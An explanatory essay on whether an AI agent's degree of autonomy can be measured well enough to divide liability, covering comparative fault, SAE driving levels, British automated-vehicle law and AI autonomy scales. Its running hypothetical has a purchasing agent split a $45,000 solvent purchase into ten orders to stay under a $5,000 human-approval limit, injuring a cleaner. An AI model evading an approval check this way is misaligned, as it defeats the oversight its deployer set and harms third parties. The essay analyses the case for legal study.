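# Can degree of autonomy be measured well enough to apportion responsibility for AI harms?

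## What a measure of autonomy would have to do

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps. They place orders, write and run code, move money and send messages, often with little supervision. When an agent causes harm, the parties involved are usually the developer who built it, the deployer who configured it and put it to work, and the user who instructs or supervises it. A recurring proposal is to divide the cost of compensation among them according to how autonomously the agent acted. Autonomy here means the extent to which a system acts without human direction or intervention. There is disagreement about whether that is one quantity or several that share a name.

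The proposal predates the current agents. In 2017 members of the European Parliament voted 451 to 138 for *Civil law rules on robotics*, a resolution calling for an EU directive. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, they worried that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool of its maker, owner or user, and the less the ordinary liability rules may cover it. Nine years later, the matter is no more settled. In October, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US administration is counting on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI companies careful. It is unclear, though, whether the blame for a rogue agent falls on the company that built the model or on the business that used it. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable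 without proof of carelessness. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in the law, above all for model developers.

### The solvent case

In a hypothetical case, a building company uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. The company requires an employee to approve any order over $5,000. Over one quarter, the agent assessed 500 orders above that limit, recommending 400 and advising against 100. The employee rejected ten of the orders it recommended and otherwise followed its advice. The agent then split a $45,000 purchase of industrial solvent into ten orders of $4,500, and nobody reviewed any of them. The solvent burned a cleaner from outside the company, and the cleaner's damages come to $300,000.

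The developer is the software firm that built the agent, the deployer is the building company, and the user is the employee. Each can plausibly blame somebody else. The developer can point to a limit that applied to single orders and not to totals. The company can reply that it never asked for an agent that splits orders. The employee never saw the solvent orders.

### Kinds of responsibility

Some of the confusion over cases like this arises because "responsible" has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

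Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the solvent case, the agent's splitting of the order meets this test, as do the company's per-order limit, the developer's decision to ship an agent that could behave this way, and perhaps the way somebody stored the solvent. The test determines only whether something is a cause, so it doesn't rank these factors, and a machine can meet it as easily as a person can.

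Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that go with a position. The employee's task was to review orders above $5,000, so the ten small orders fell outside it. The company and the developer have duties of care towards people their conduct may injure. The agent had a task but no duties, because on Porter and colleagues' account an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

An actor is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, could have chosen otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that they failed to meet some standard of care or respect for others. The employee neither controlled the ten orders nor knew about them. The company's responsibility is harder to judge, because human buyers have long split purchases to get under approval limits, and a manager who set a per-order limit could arguably have foreseen this.

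Legal liability has its own conditions, which vary with the legal route. In common-law countries, the usual route is negligence. The cleaner has to show that a defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury falls within the scope of the duty. Open Casebook's *Cause-in-Fact* gives the standard of proof for causation as more probable than not.

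That standard already matters in this case. Suppose the cleaner argues that the company should have had a human review the solvent purchase. The employee rejected ten of the 400 orders the agent recommended, or 2.5%. On that record, a reviewer would probably have approved the solvent, and if so, the missing review made no difference. The cleaner's lawyer would answer that $45,000 of a hazardous chemical is not an average order. Both points seem fair, and a court would have to weigh them before assigning percentages of responsibility.

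### How courts divide a loss

In *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, Edelman (2007) counted 46 US states that use comparative fault, under which each party's share depends on its fault and on how strongly that fault contributed to the harm. The jury assigns percentages that add up to 100. On a verdict form approved by Colorado's Supreme Court, jurors first decide whether each side was negligent and whether its negligence was a proximate cause of the injury. They then divide the combined negligence between the parties, without regard to the sum at stake.

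One source of guidance on those percentages is the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts* (2000), in which judges, practitioners and scholars set out US common law. The first factor in section 8 is the nature of the person's risk-creating conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it, or intent to do harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. Autonomy is not part of either factor, so an expert who wants a jury to use an autonomy score has to connect it to one of them, for instance by arguing that the company knew how freely the agent could spend and ran the risk anyway.

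"Strength" is hard to define here. The Restatement's drafters warn in a comment that talk of shares of causation wrongly suggests that an indivisible injury can be divided by cause. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines multiple meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another. Canadian courts avoid the problem because, according to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, they compare how far each party departed from the standard of care, not how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the injury. So even a good measure of the agent's causal contribution would help assess only one of the Restatement's two factors, and it would be of very little use in Canada.

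Suppose the jury puts 60% on the building company and 40% on the developer. Under proportionate liability the company owes $180,000 and the developer $120,000, and if the developer has gone bankrupt, the cleaner doesn't get that $120,000. Under joint and several liability the cleaner can collect the whole $300,000 from either defendant, though only once, as *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) explains for Pennsylvania. Whoever paid then sues the other defendant for its share, which is called a contribution claim. A mistaken percentage under joint and several liability therefore mostly costs one company money that another should have paid, while under proportionate liability the injured person may bear the mistake.

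The plaintiff's own share of the fault can matter even more. If the cleaner had been careless too and a Colorado jury assigned the cleaner 49% of the fault, the award would be $153,000, but at 50% the cleaner would get nothing.

The company will probably be liable for the employee's share, if there is one. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employer is liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment, which includes assigned work and conduct subject to the employer's control. If a jury found that the employee reviewed orders carelessly and that this contributed to the burn, the cleaner could recover the employee's share from the company.

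### Where the agent's share goes

So far, US law does not treat an AI agent as an employee. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the agency Restatement that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and cannot be principals or agents at common law. The comment includes the words "at present", and Kolt mentions a view that the case for applying agency law strengthens as systems become more autonomous. For now, the agent has no assets and the cleaner cannot sue it.

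An expert might testify that the agent accounts for 70% of what happened, the company for 20% and the employee for 10%. If the agent's part goes to the developer, the developer pays $210,000 and the company pays the remaining $90,000, which covers its own part and the employee's. If the agent's part goes to the company, the company pays everything. The expert's figures don't determine which result is right. High autonomy is consistent with both, since the developer built a system that could buy solvent unaided and the company allowed it to. Capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, depends largely on the developer, while permission to act alone came, in this case, from the company as deployer.

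Kolt would instead have courts consider each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Kolt also warns that defendants may point to an agent's autonomy to escape liability, a defence that some statutes now bar.

### Why a rank will not divide a loss

Many proposed measures of autonomy are levels, like the six levels of driving automation. Levels form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances, so level 4 is above level 2 but is not twice level 2. Saying that one amount is double another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as the scales for weight and money do. Equal spacing is not enough, as Edelman illustrates with temperature. An object at 70°C is not twice as hot as one at 35°C, because the ratio between the readings changes when they are converted to Fahrenheit (158 and 95).

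Assigning percentages of responsibility requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Suppose a court set the developer's share at the agent's level divided by the top level. On a five-level scale, the developer of a level 4 agent would owe 80%, or $240,000. If the same five levels were renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, their order would not change, so the result would be an equally good ordinal scale. But the developer's share would fall to 10/20, or $150,000, a difference of $90,000 that comes only from the choice of numbers.

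More generally, if two parties have amounts *a* and *b* of whatever the court is comparing, the share *a*/(*a* + *b*) stays the same when both amounts double but changes when both increase by ten, unless they were equal. The share is therefore meaningful only if zero means none of the quantity and both amounts are in the same units.

Negligence itself has trouble meeting these conditions. Edelman's way round it is to work with shortfalls from reasonable care. Let *x\** be the care that party A should have taken and Δ*x* the amount by which A fell short, with *y\** and Δ*y* the same for party B. If one scale fits both kinds of care, A's share is

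Δ*x* / (Δ*x* + Δ*y*).

A developer's testing and a company's supervision have no common scale, so that sum means nothing. Edelman then divides each shortfall by the care that was due, which makes A's share

(Δ*x*/*x\**) / (Δ*x*/*x\** + Δ*y*/*y\**).

Suppose the developer should have run 200 tests for attempts to get around spending limits but ran 100, a shortfall of 50%. The company should have spent 40 hours auditing the agent's purchases but spent 10, a shortfall of 75%. The developer's share is 0.5/1.25, or 40%, and the company's is 60%, which gives the $120,000 and $180,000 used above.

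That calculation includes how much care was due, but not an autonomy score. An agent that acts alone presumably calls for more care, so this may be the most natural place to use a measure of autonomy. But converting a score into a number of tests or hours would still require a judgment about reasonable care, the kind juries already make.

The formula also may not suit the solvent case. Edelman finds that these relative shares match each side's contribution to the expected damages when the two sides' care multiplies, so that each magnifies the effect of the other. In the solvent case, one side's care looks more like a substitute for the other's, since either better testing or better auditing might have been enough. The simple formula matches contributions when care is a substitute, but the different scales rule it out. Edelman also concedes that a change of variables turns one model into the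 other, so the result still depends partly on how the expert chooses to count.

### Five tests for "well enough"

A measure of autonomy can be good enough for research and still be of little use for dividing the cleaner's $300,000. Its usefulness for that purpose depends on its reliability, validity for the event in question, resolution, resistance to manipulation, and availability after the harm.

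Reliability means that different raters, or repeated measurements, give the same result. Each percentage point in this case is worth $3,000. If the developer's expert and the company's expert work from the same records and reach figures 20 points apart, they disagree about $60,000, and the jury ends up choosing between them.

Two experts can agree and both be measuring the wrong thing, so a measure also has to be valid, meaning that it captures what people use it to show. It has to be valid for the event that did the damage, not just for the product in general. A score based on the quarter's 500 reviewed orders would describe an agent under constant human supervision, but the solvent arrived through ten orders that no one supervised.

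Resolution is how finely the measure distinguishes degrees of autonomy. With five levels, even if they were evenly spaced, the award would change in steps of $60,000. Where a plaintiff who is 50% responsible recovers nothing, one step could determine whether the plaintiff recovers anything.

People will also try to manipulate any score that affects who pays. If high autonomy shifts the loss to the developer, a deployer gains by reviewing less. If it shifts the loss to the deployer, the deployer gains by adding a person who clicks "approve" without reading, and a developer who fears a high rating can market the product as a mere assistant. The problem took a stranger form in the solvent case, where supervision depended on a single number, the $5,000 limit, and the agent got under it with no human involved.

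Finally, the measure has to be available after the harm has happened. An injured cleaner starts with no access to the agent's settings, its records or the version of the model that placed the orders. Kolt notes that people outside the leading AI companies have limited information about how those companies design and test their agents. Even a precise test fails this requirement if only the developer can run it, or if the developer has since replaced the agent.

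### What courts ask of an expert, and of a jury

In US federal courts, an expert using an autonomy score would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering the expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge who decides the facts, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case (Trial Magazine, 2025). The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 1, 2023. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* describes the change as a clarification, and Cruz (2023), in *Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, maintains that the burden had always been on the side offering the expert.

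These requirements only partly cover the five tests. A judge who applied them strictly would catch an unreliable score, and probably also one that described the reviewed orders and not the solvent. But the requirements don't address whether a scale is fine enough to split $300,000. A judge could properly admit a sound five-level rating, and the jurors could then read more into it than it supports.

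Forensic evidence is perhaps the nearest comparison, since many autonomy ratings would also come from people using their judgment to apply criteria. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a presidential council's project on forensic testimony, asked whether the rule-makers could "change a comma" in the rule to justify adding a long note on reliability standards, and was told no. The committee's note to the 2023 amendment does, however, advise forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and an article on JD Supra concludes that experts should disclose the error rate. An autonomy score with no known error rate would be harder to defend as evidence.

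Juries, however, already assign percentages of responsibility without any metric. In Edelman's example, a landlord skimped on asbestos removal and a tenant who smoked developed lung cancer. Jurors have no obvious way to compare the money the landlord saved with the packs the tenant smoked, and they get no guidance, but they still have to return a number. Edelman allows that some may pick the outcome they want and work back from it.

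So an autonomy measure need not be perfect to be worth having, but it has to do better than an unaided jury. Jurors may give an expert's figure of 62.4% more weight than the method behind it deserves, because it looks like a finding, while a jury's own estimate of 60% is openly a judgment.

### Three uses

How good the measure has to be depends on what it is used for. A legislature could use it as a threshold that triggers a duty, for example by requiring any agent that can spend money without approval to keep a log of its purchases. This use requires only a ranking of agents by autonomy and a clear cut-off, and errors matter only near the cut-off. People could still manipulate the measure, as the $5,000 limit shows.

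A lawyer could instead offer the measure as evidence about a party's care. Under the Restatement of Agency, principals are liable for harm they cause by negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The cleaner's lawyer would argue that the building company let its agent act freely below $5,000 and supervised it too little. The agent's freedom is relevant to how much supervision it needed. Jurors would weigh the rating along with the other evidence, so even a rough rating could help, provided it described the orders that led to the burn.

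The ambitious use of an autonomy score is a formula that converts it into percentage shares of responsibility. Such a formula needs a ratio scale, must pass all five tests, and needs a separate rule for who bears the agent's share. Lawmakers had not tried one even for cars when Clausen Miller's *Apportionment of Liability in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2020) surveyed the field. By then, thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia had laws on autonomous vehicles, but none of those laws specified how to apportion liability. Eight states had addressed the question by deferring to existing law.

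## Using autonomy levels to decide who is responsible

There is a good case for courts using autonomy levels to determine which duties each party had, even though the levels don't convert into percentages of responsibility.

One advantage of autonomy levels is that a contract, an insurance policy or a jury instruction can refer to "level 4" far more easily than to a page of statistics. Another is that everyone can know the level before anything goes wrong. A building company choosing between two purchasing agents could look up each one's level, work out how much supervision it would have to provide, and buy insurance to match. After an injury, nobody would have to reconstruct the agent's reasoning to find out who should have been supervising it.

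Autonomy levels are attractive mainly because they connect liability to control. If a person can see what a system is about to do and can stop it, it seems fair to hold that person responsible for not stopping it. If the design gives the person no such opportunity, the developer is better placed to prevent the harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, argues that if courts held the most autonomous agents to a higher standard of care, developers would have a reason to build in controls such as user approval of payments.

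### The six levels of driving automation

The best-known scale, usually called J3016, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of engineers. The April 2021 edition is still current, although ISO, the international standards body, has marked its joint version with SAE (2021) for revision.

The scale depends on three definitions. The "dynamic driving task" consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination or when to travel. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions the system can handle, such as road types, speeds, weather and areas. The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or is about to leave that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a reasonably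 safe stop, for example on the shoulder.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
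| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control is a level 1 feature because it controls speed while the driver steers. A level 2 feature controls both speed and steering, but the driver still has to supervise it. The human's role changes most at level 3, where a person using a traffic-jam feature can stop supervising but must both respond to takeover alerts and notice obvious mechanical failures, such as a broken suspension.

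At level 4, nobody has to respond to the car's alerts. If the person in the driver's seat sleeps through an alert that the motorway is about to end, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system works, so it can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

These levels apply to the feature in use, not to the car. One car might have level 1 cruise control, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking, so the level at any moment depends on which one the driver has switched on.

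### What a lawyer can take from the standard

SAE International describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", though it hopes they will help settle the scope of laws and regulations. It notes that some US states have defined "autonomous" vehicles in a way that roughly matches level 3 and above. But several features of the standard make it a poor measure of who was responsible for a crash.

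The manufacturer assigns an automated driving feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International maintains that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A level 5 feature that encounters a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to level 4. A level 4 feature in a test car remains level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

The design also fixes the human's role. Someone who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature still counts as the user who is ready to take over. This is arguably useful for a negligence claim, because the level identifies a job that the sleeper should have been doing, which Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. The level is not evidence of whether anyone did the job, which has to be established through crash records and trials.

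SAE International also calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers serve as names, and rules out fractions such as 2.5. A nominal scale is even weaker than the ordinal one described earlier. The levels are still ordered in one respect, since the human's part in the driving never grows as the number rises. But SAE International means that a higher number does not indicate better or more sophisticated technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather needs much more capable technology. The scale combines the system's role and the difficulty of its surroundings in one number, so a complete description also needs the operational design domain.

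SAE International deliberately avoids the word "control" in its standard because the word's legal, technical and popular meanings differ. A lawyer who argues that a level 3 rating shows who had control is going further than the standard's drafters chose to go.

People use the levels widely anyway. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that buyers use them when choosing a car, and that manufacturers and policymakers use them in their communication. They also found a gap between the clarity the standard provides and what its audiences understand, but they concede that a clearly better scale would be hard to devise.

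### The single threshold in British law

Britain has gone further than most countries in writing the idea into law. Interface bases its proposal for AI agents on two British statutes, which it describes as classifying systems by level of autonomy, but the statutes work differently.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle's motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Secretary of State applies the test to particular locations and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

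Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity should be of good repute and good financial standing, and is named in a public register. When the Law Commission announced the proposals in *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, it said this entity, not the person in the driving seat, would face regulatory sanctions if something went wrong.

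The authorisation also specifies whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it while the feature is engaged. Under the Act, a user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, but remains responsible for other things, such as unpaid tolls.

The immunity can end during a journey. Suppose a car gives the user-in-charge ten seconds to take over. The user is not guilty of an offence if the car runs a red light after eight seconds, but generally loses the immunity if it does so after twelve. The exception is an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who did not take over. A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the authorisation must make it possible to establish which feature, if any, was engaged at any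 given moment.

The earlier *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* governs compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most property damage. Victims do not need to prove that anyone was at fault, as the Scottish Law Commission explains in an overview of its joint work with the Law Commission.

The insurer can then recover money from anyone else who was liable to the victim. For example, if it compensates a pedestrian and believes that defective software caused the crash, it can claim from the manufacturer if a court finds that the manufacturer would have been liable to the pedestrian under the ordinary law. If the pedestrian was partly to blame, the court reduces the insurer's liability as if the vehicle's behaviour had been the insurer's own fault. The court may therefore have to weigh the vehicle's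 behaviour against the pedestrian's carelessness, but the Act provides no scale for doing so.

Neither Act's definitions use levels of automation. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is "driving itself" if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The 2024 Act adds the yes-or-no question of whether the feature needs a user-in-charge. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's report *Automated Vehicles* (2022) led to the 2024 Act. It explains the SAE levels among its key concepts, but according to the overview, the authorities would decide whether a feature meets "the legal threshold of self-driving".

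According to techUK's *Law Commission releases new report on legal framework for Automated Vehicles*, there needs to be a clear line between driver assistance and self-driving because people who have been allowed to stop watching the road cannot fairly be held responsible for what they failed to notice. Very good driver assistance may look much like self-driving, but the driver's legal position is completely different.

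Interface mentions a threshold at which liability moves away from the occupant, which is the right direction. The threshold is roughly where SAE's level 3 begins. But a level 3 label wouldn't be enough to pass the British test, because the test requires an acceptable standard of safety and SAE's levels imply no judgment about performance. The Acts are therefore a precedent for using autonomy to decide which legal rules apply, but they give little support to moving a larger share of the loss to the developer with each level.

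The scheme also has a short record. The 2018 Act's rules on insurers have been in force since April 2021. The 2024 Act depends on further regulations, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. A September 2026 summary by Carrilho gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

One part of the scheme, a permit for driverless passenger services, opened in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The cars, which run on Uber with Wayve's technology, have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) was still discussing the criteria for consenting to driverless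 services. British experience can't yet show whether the division of responsibility works well.

### Levels for AI agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Smakman, Soder and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the approach to AI agents. Interface's brief, a longer version of the paper, describes five levels based on how broad the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments.

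According to the brief's summary, liability stays largely with the user at levels 1 and 2, where agents perform narrow tasks under substantial oversight. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developers and integrators who make the agent's more advanced decisions possible. At level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, its developers and providers bear more of the liability. However, a later passage in the brief leaves liability with the user through level 3 and moves it away only at levels 4 and 5, so it is unclear who is liable at level 3.

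Interface offers these as rules of thumb and attaches no percentages. It expects courts to use the levels mainly to decide what reasonable care required of each party. Legislators could also use them to decide where strict liability should apply. The brief suggests that systems at levels 1 to 3 are probably not dangerous enough to justify it, but that those at level 5 may be. For level 4, the answer would depend on whether checks such as approval of plans and transactions reduce the risk enough.

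Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) also describe five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but these are a guide for designers and include no rule about liability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action.

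Each of their levels corresponds to a role for the user:

- At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent does most of the work and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
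- At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent involves only when it is stuck or when an action needs permission.
- At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so the user may be another AI agent. An agent could therefore have an attentive user and still have no human supervising it. This is a serious limitation for a court deciding which person should pay.

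### Placing the solvent case

The purchasing agent looks like level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The employee approves large orders, and the $5,000 limit is the kind of condition for seeking approval that they expect at this level. But nobody had to approve the ten solvent orders, so for those the employee was at most an observer, as at level 5. The agent as a product still wasn't level 5, because a level 5 agent has no approval step.

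Interface's scale is harder to apply. Purchasing is a fairly narrow function, which suggests a low level, but the agent could choose and place orders by itself, which suggests a high one. The brief associates user approval of payments with levels 3 and 4, so one of those seems right for orders above $5,000. The lack of oversight below that limit points to level 5. Since the same agent can rank low on one criterion and high on another, autonomy may not be a single quantity.

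The $45,000 purchase therefore has two plausible levels, depending on whether it is treated as one purchase or ten orders. As one purchase, it was level 4 and should have gone to the employee for approval, as the agent's design intended. The agent moved all of it to level 5 by splitting it into ten orders.

Suppose a rule made the developer pay 50% of the loss at level 4 and 90% at level 5, with the company paying the rest. Neither proposal contains these figures, but turning levels into shares would require some such rule. The developer would owe $150,000 if the court rated the product and $270,000 if it rated the ten orders. The two sides could therefore disagree over $120,000 even if they agreed on everything the agent did.

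SAE's practice of rating the feature in use rather than the whole car would help a little. A court could treat buying below $5,000 as one feature and buying above it as another. But SAE expects level 3 and level 4 features to recognise and enforce the limits of their own operational design domains. The purchasing agent kept every order within its limit while the total far exceeded it, and the autonomy level doesn't determine whether the limit applies to each order or to the total.

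It is also unclear which party counts as the user. Interface groups everyone into developers and users, and its developers include anyone who shapes what the agent can do. The building company arguably belongs in both groups, because it used the agent and also set the limit that left small orders unsupervised. In that case, moving liability from "the user" to "the developer" would make the company liable as a developer instead of as a user.

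In the sense used in Britain's 2024 Act, the agent was acting autonomously, because nobody was monitoring the ten orders. But under the 2018 Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if it does *not need* to be monitored, and an agent that split orders to get under an approval limit probably did need to be. If a court treated the agent like a car that still needs a driver's attention, the company would remain responsible for using it unsupervised. Interface's scale, by contrast, treats the same lack of supervision as a reason to move liability to the developer.

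### Agents without boundaries or official approval

Interface acknowledges that cars and AI agents differ. Driving is complicated, but it takes place in a somewhat bounded domain, and it is fairly clear what it means for a person to steer, accelerate or brake. Interface leaves it to future research to find comparable actions for agents. An agent with a web browser and a payment card might book a flight, hire a contractor and delete a database in one afternoon, and a user could have real control over one of these actions and none over the others.

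This objection is weaker for a purchasing agent than for a general-purpose one. A company can list permitted suppliers, goods and amounts, which together would work much like an operational design domain. In the solvent case, the limit covered the price of each order but not the total or the danger of the goods. Feng and colleagues ask a related question about how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Anyone who classifies an agent as level 4 assumes that it can do this.

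The lack of official approval for agents is more serious. A British user-in-charge can look away from the road because the Secretary of State has decided that the vehicle can drive safely without them. Nobody gives a comparable assurance about agents. Interface replies that users must therefore take more care in choosing an agent, and that developers must provide clear information about its capabilities and safety. This is reasonable, but it makes the autonomy level less informative, because the care a user owes then also depends on the quality of the documentation.

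Feng and colleagues' proposal for "autonomy certificates" could fill part of the gap. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the agent's specifications or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

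They suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the evaluators repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

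The result would depend heavily on the choice of tasks. With the $5,000 rule in place, the purchasing agent could finish without help and count as level 5 if evaluators tested it only on small orders, but it would need approvals and count as level 4 if they included large ones. The procedure also partly measures capability, because an incompetent agent would need more help and so receive a lower level. Feng and colleagues want to keep capability separate from autonomy.

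Even so, a certificate would help the cleaner by providing a dated document from an independent body about how much supervision the agent was supposed to have. It would help less if the building company had changed the agent's settings. A spending limit in the agent's instructions would presumably be part of its specifications, so the company could invalidate the developer's certificate by changing that one number.

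### Choosing more autonomy to pay less

When high autonomy shifts the loss to the developer, users have an incentive to review less. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because somebody else will bear the loss. Interface raises this objection to its own proposal, warning that users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents because they believe they would be "off the hook".

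The solvent case shows how this could happen. Suppose the building company had raised its approval limit from $5,000 to $50,000. The agent could then have bought the solvent in a single order, and nobody would have reviewed it. The purchase would look like level 5 on any reading. Under the invented rule above, the company would owe $30,000 rather than the $150,000 it would owe for a level 4 purchase, even though its own decision had made the purchase less safe.

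Interface replies that neither users nor developers should ever be entirely free of responsibility. Users would remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it, while developers would have to build in reasonable opportunities for oversight and provide safeguards for when it fails. British law has narrower rules of this kind. Under the 2018 Act, an insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of a vehicle if that person's negligence in letting it drive itself at the wrong time was the sole cause of the accident. A policy can also exclude the insured person's own losses that result directly from software changes the policy prohibits. Under the 2024 Act, a user-in-charge loses the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the self-driving feature works outside its authorised conditions.

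If an approval step keeps an agent at level 4, developers have an incentive to add one to avoid the liability that comes with level 5. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and the employee in the solvent case approved 390 of the 400 orders the agent recommended. An approval step like this might not make an agent much safer, so Interface's argument that levels would encourage better controls holds only if somebody checks that the controls work.

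Interface's reply seems to deal with the moral hazard, at least if courts apply it firmly. But it gives up much of the simplicity that made levels attractive. Once the company's liability depends on whether it was careless to choose a level 5 agent, set the limit at $50,000 and leave the orders unreviewed, the jury can no longer decide the case from the level alone. It has to judge how far the company fell short of reasonable care, as it would under comparative fault without levels.

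## Scoring autonomy from an agent's design and use

A jury judging how far each party fell short of reasonable care needs to know what the agent could do, how long it ran by itself and how often anyone checked on it, as well as its autonomy level. Researchers in robotics and AI have tried to measure these things directly, either from a system's design or from records of its use.

This approach has advantages over levels. An SAE level depends on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, while anyone with access can read an agent's code or count the orders that a person approved. Some of the measurements also have a true zero, so ten minutes without supervision is twice as long as five. A court could also, in principle, measure the agent that caused the harm and not just the category it belongs to. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) expect such measurements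 to help organisations allocate accountability and clarify liability between developers and users.

### Three scores for a robot

The most ambitious attempt to score autonomy in robotics began in 2003, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together people from more than 20 government organisations that worked with unmanned vehicles. Over 17 workshops, the group developed a framework called ALFUS, which Huang, Messina and Albus describe in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007).

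The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in pursuit of its assigned goals. A washing machine needs nobody during its wash cycle, but it isn't highly autonomous by this definition. ALFUS therefore scores a robot on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans.

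Each axis has its own metrics. One metric for human independence is the fraction of the mission during which an operator interacts with the robot. This fraction is 66% to 95% at reference level 1, 36% to 65% at level 4, and 6% to 35% at level 7, and it approaches zero at level 10.

To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it into tasks and subtasks, scores the smallest subtasks on each relevant metric, and averages the scores upwards. In one example, a subtask of a reconnaissance mission scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2. Its combined score is

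(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. The method in the example would combine two scores of 10 into an 11. Huang and colleagues list whether weights should add up to a fixed number as an unsolved problem. Until the group had written guidelines, it allowed only weights of one, to include a metric, and zero, to exclude it.

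They weren't sure that averaging was right either. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out complex tactics, so the lower of its two scores may be more informative than the mean. They thought a single index merging all three axes would probably be too simple. They described three possible designs with scores for mission, environment and independence of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6), each adding up to 15. A jury that heard only the total would not know that the second robot runs with much less human involvement than the others.

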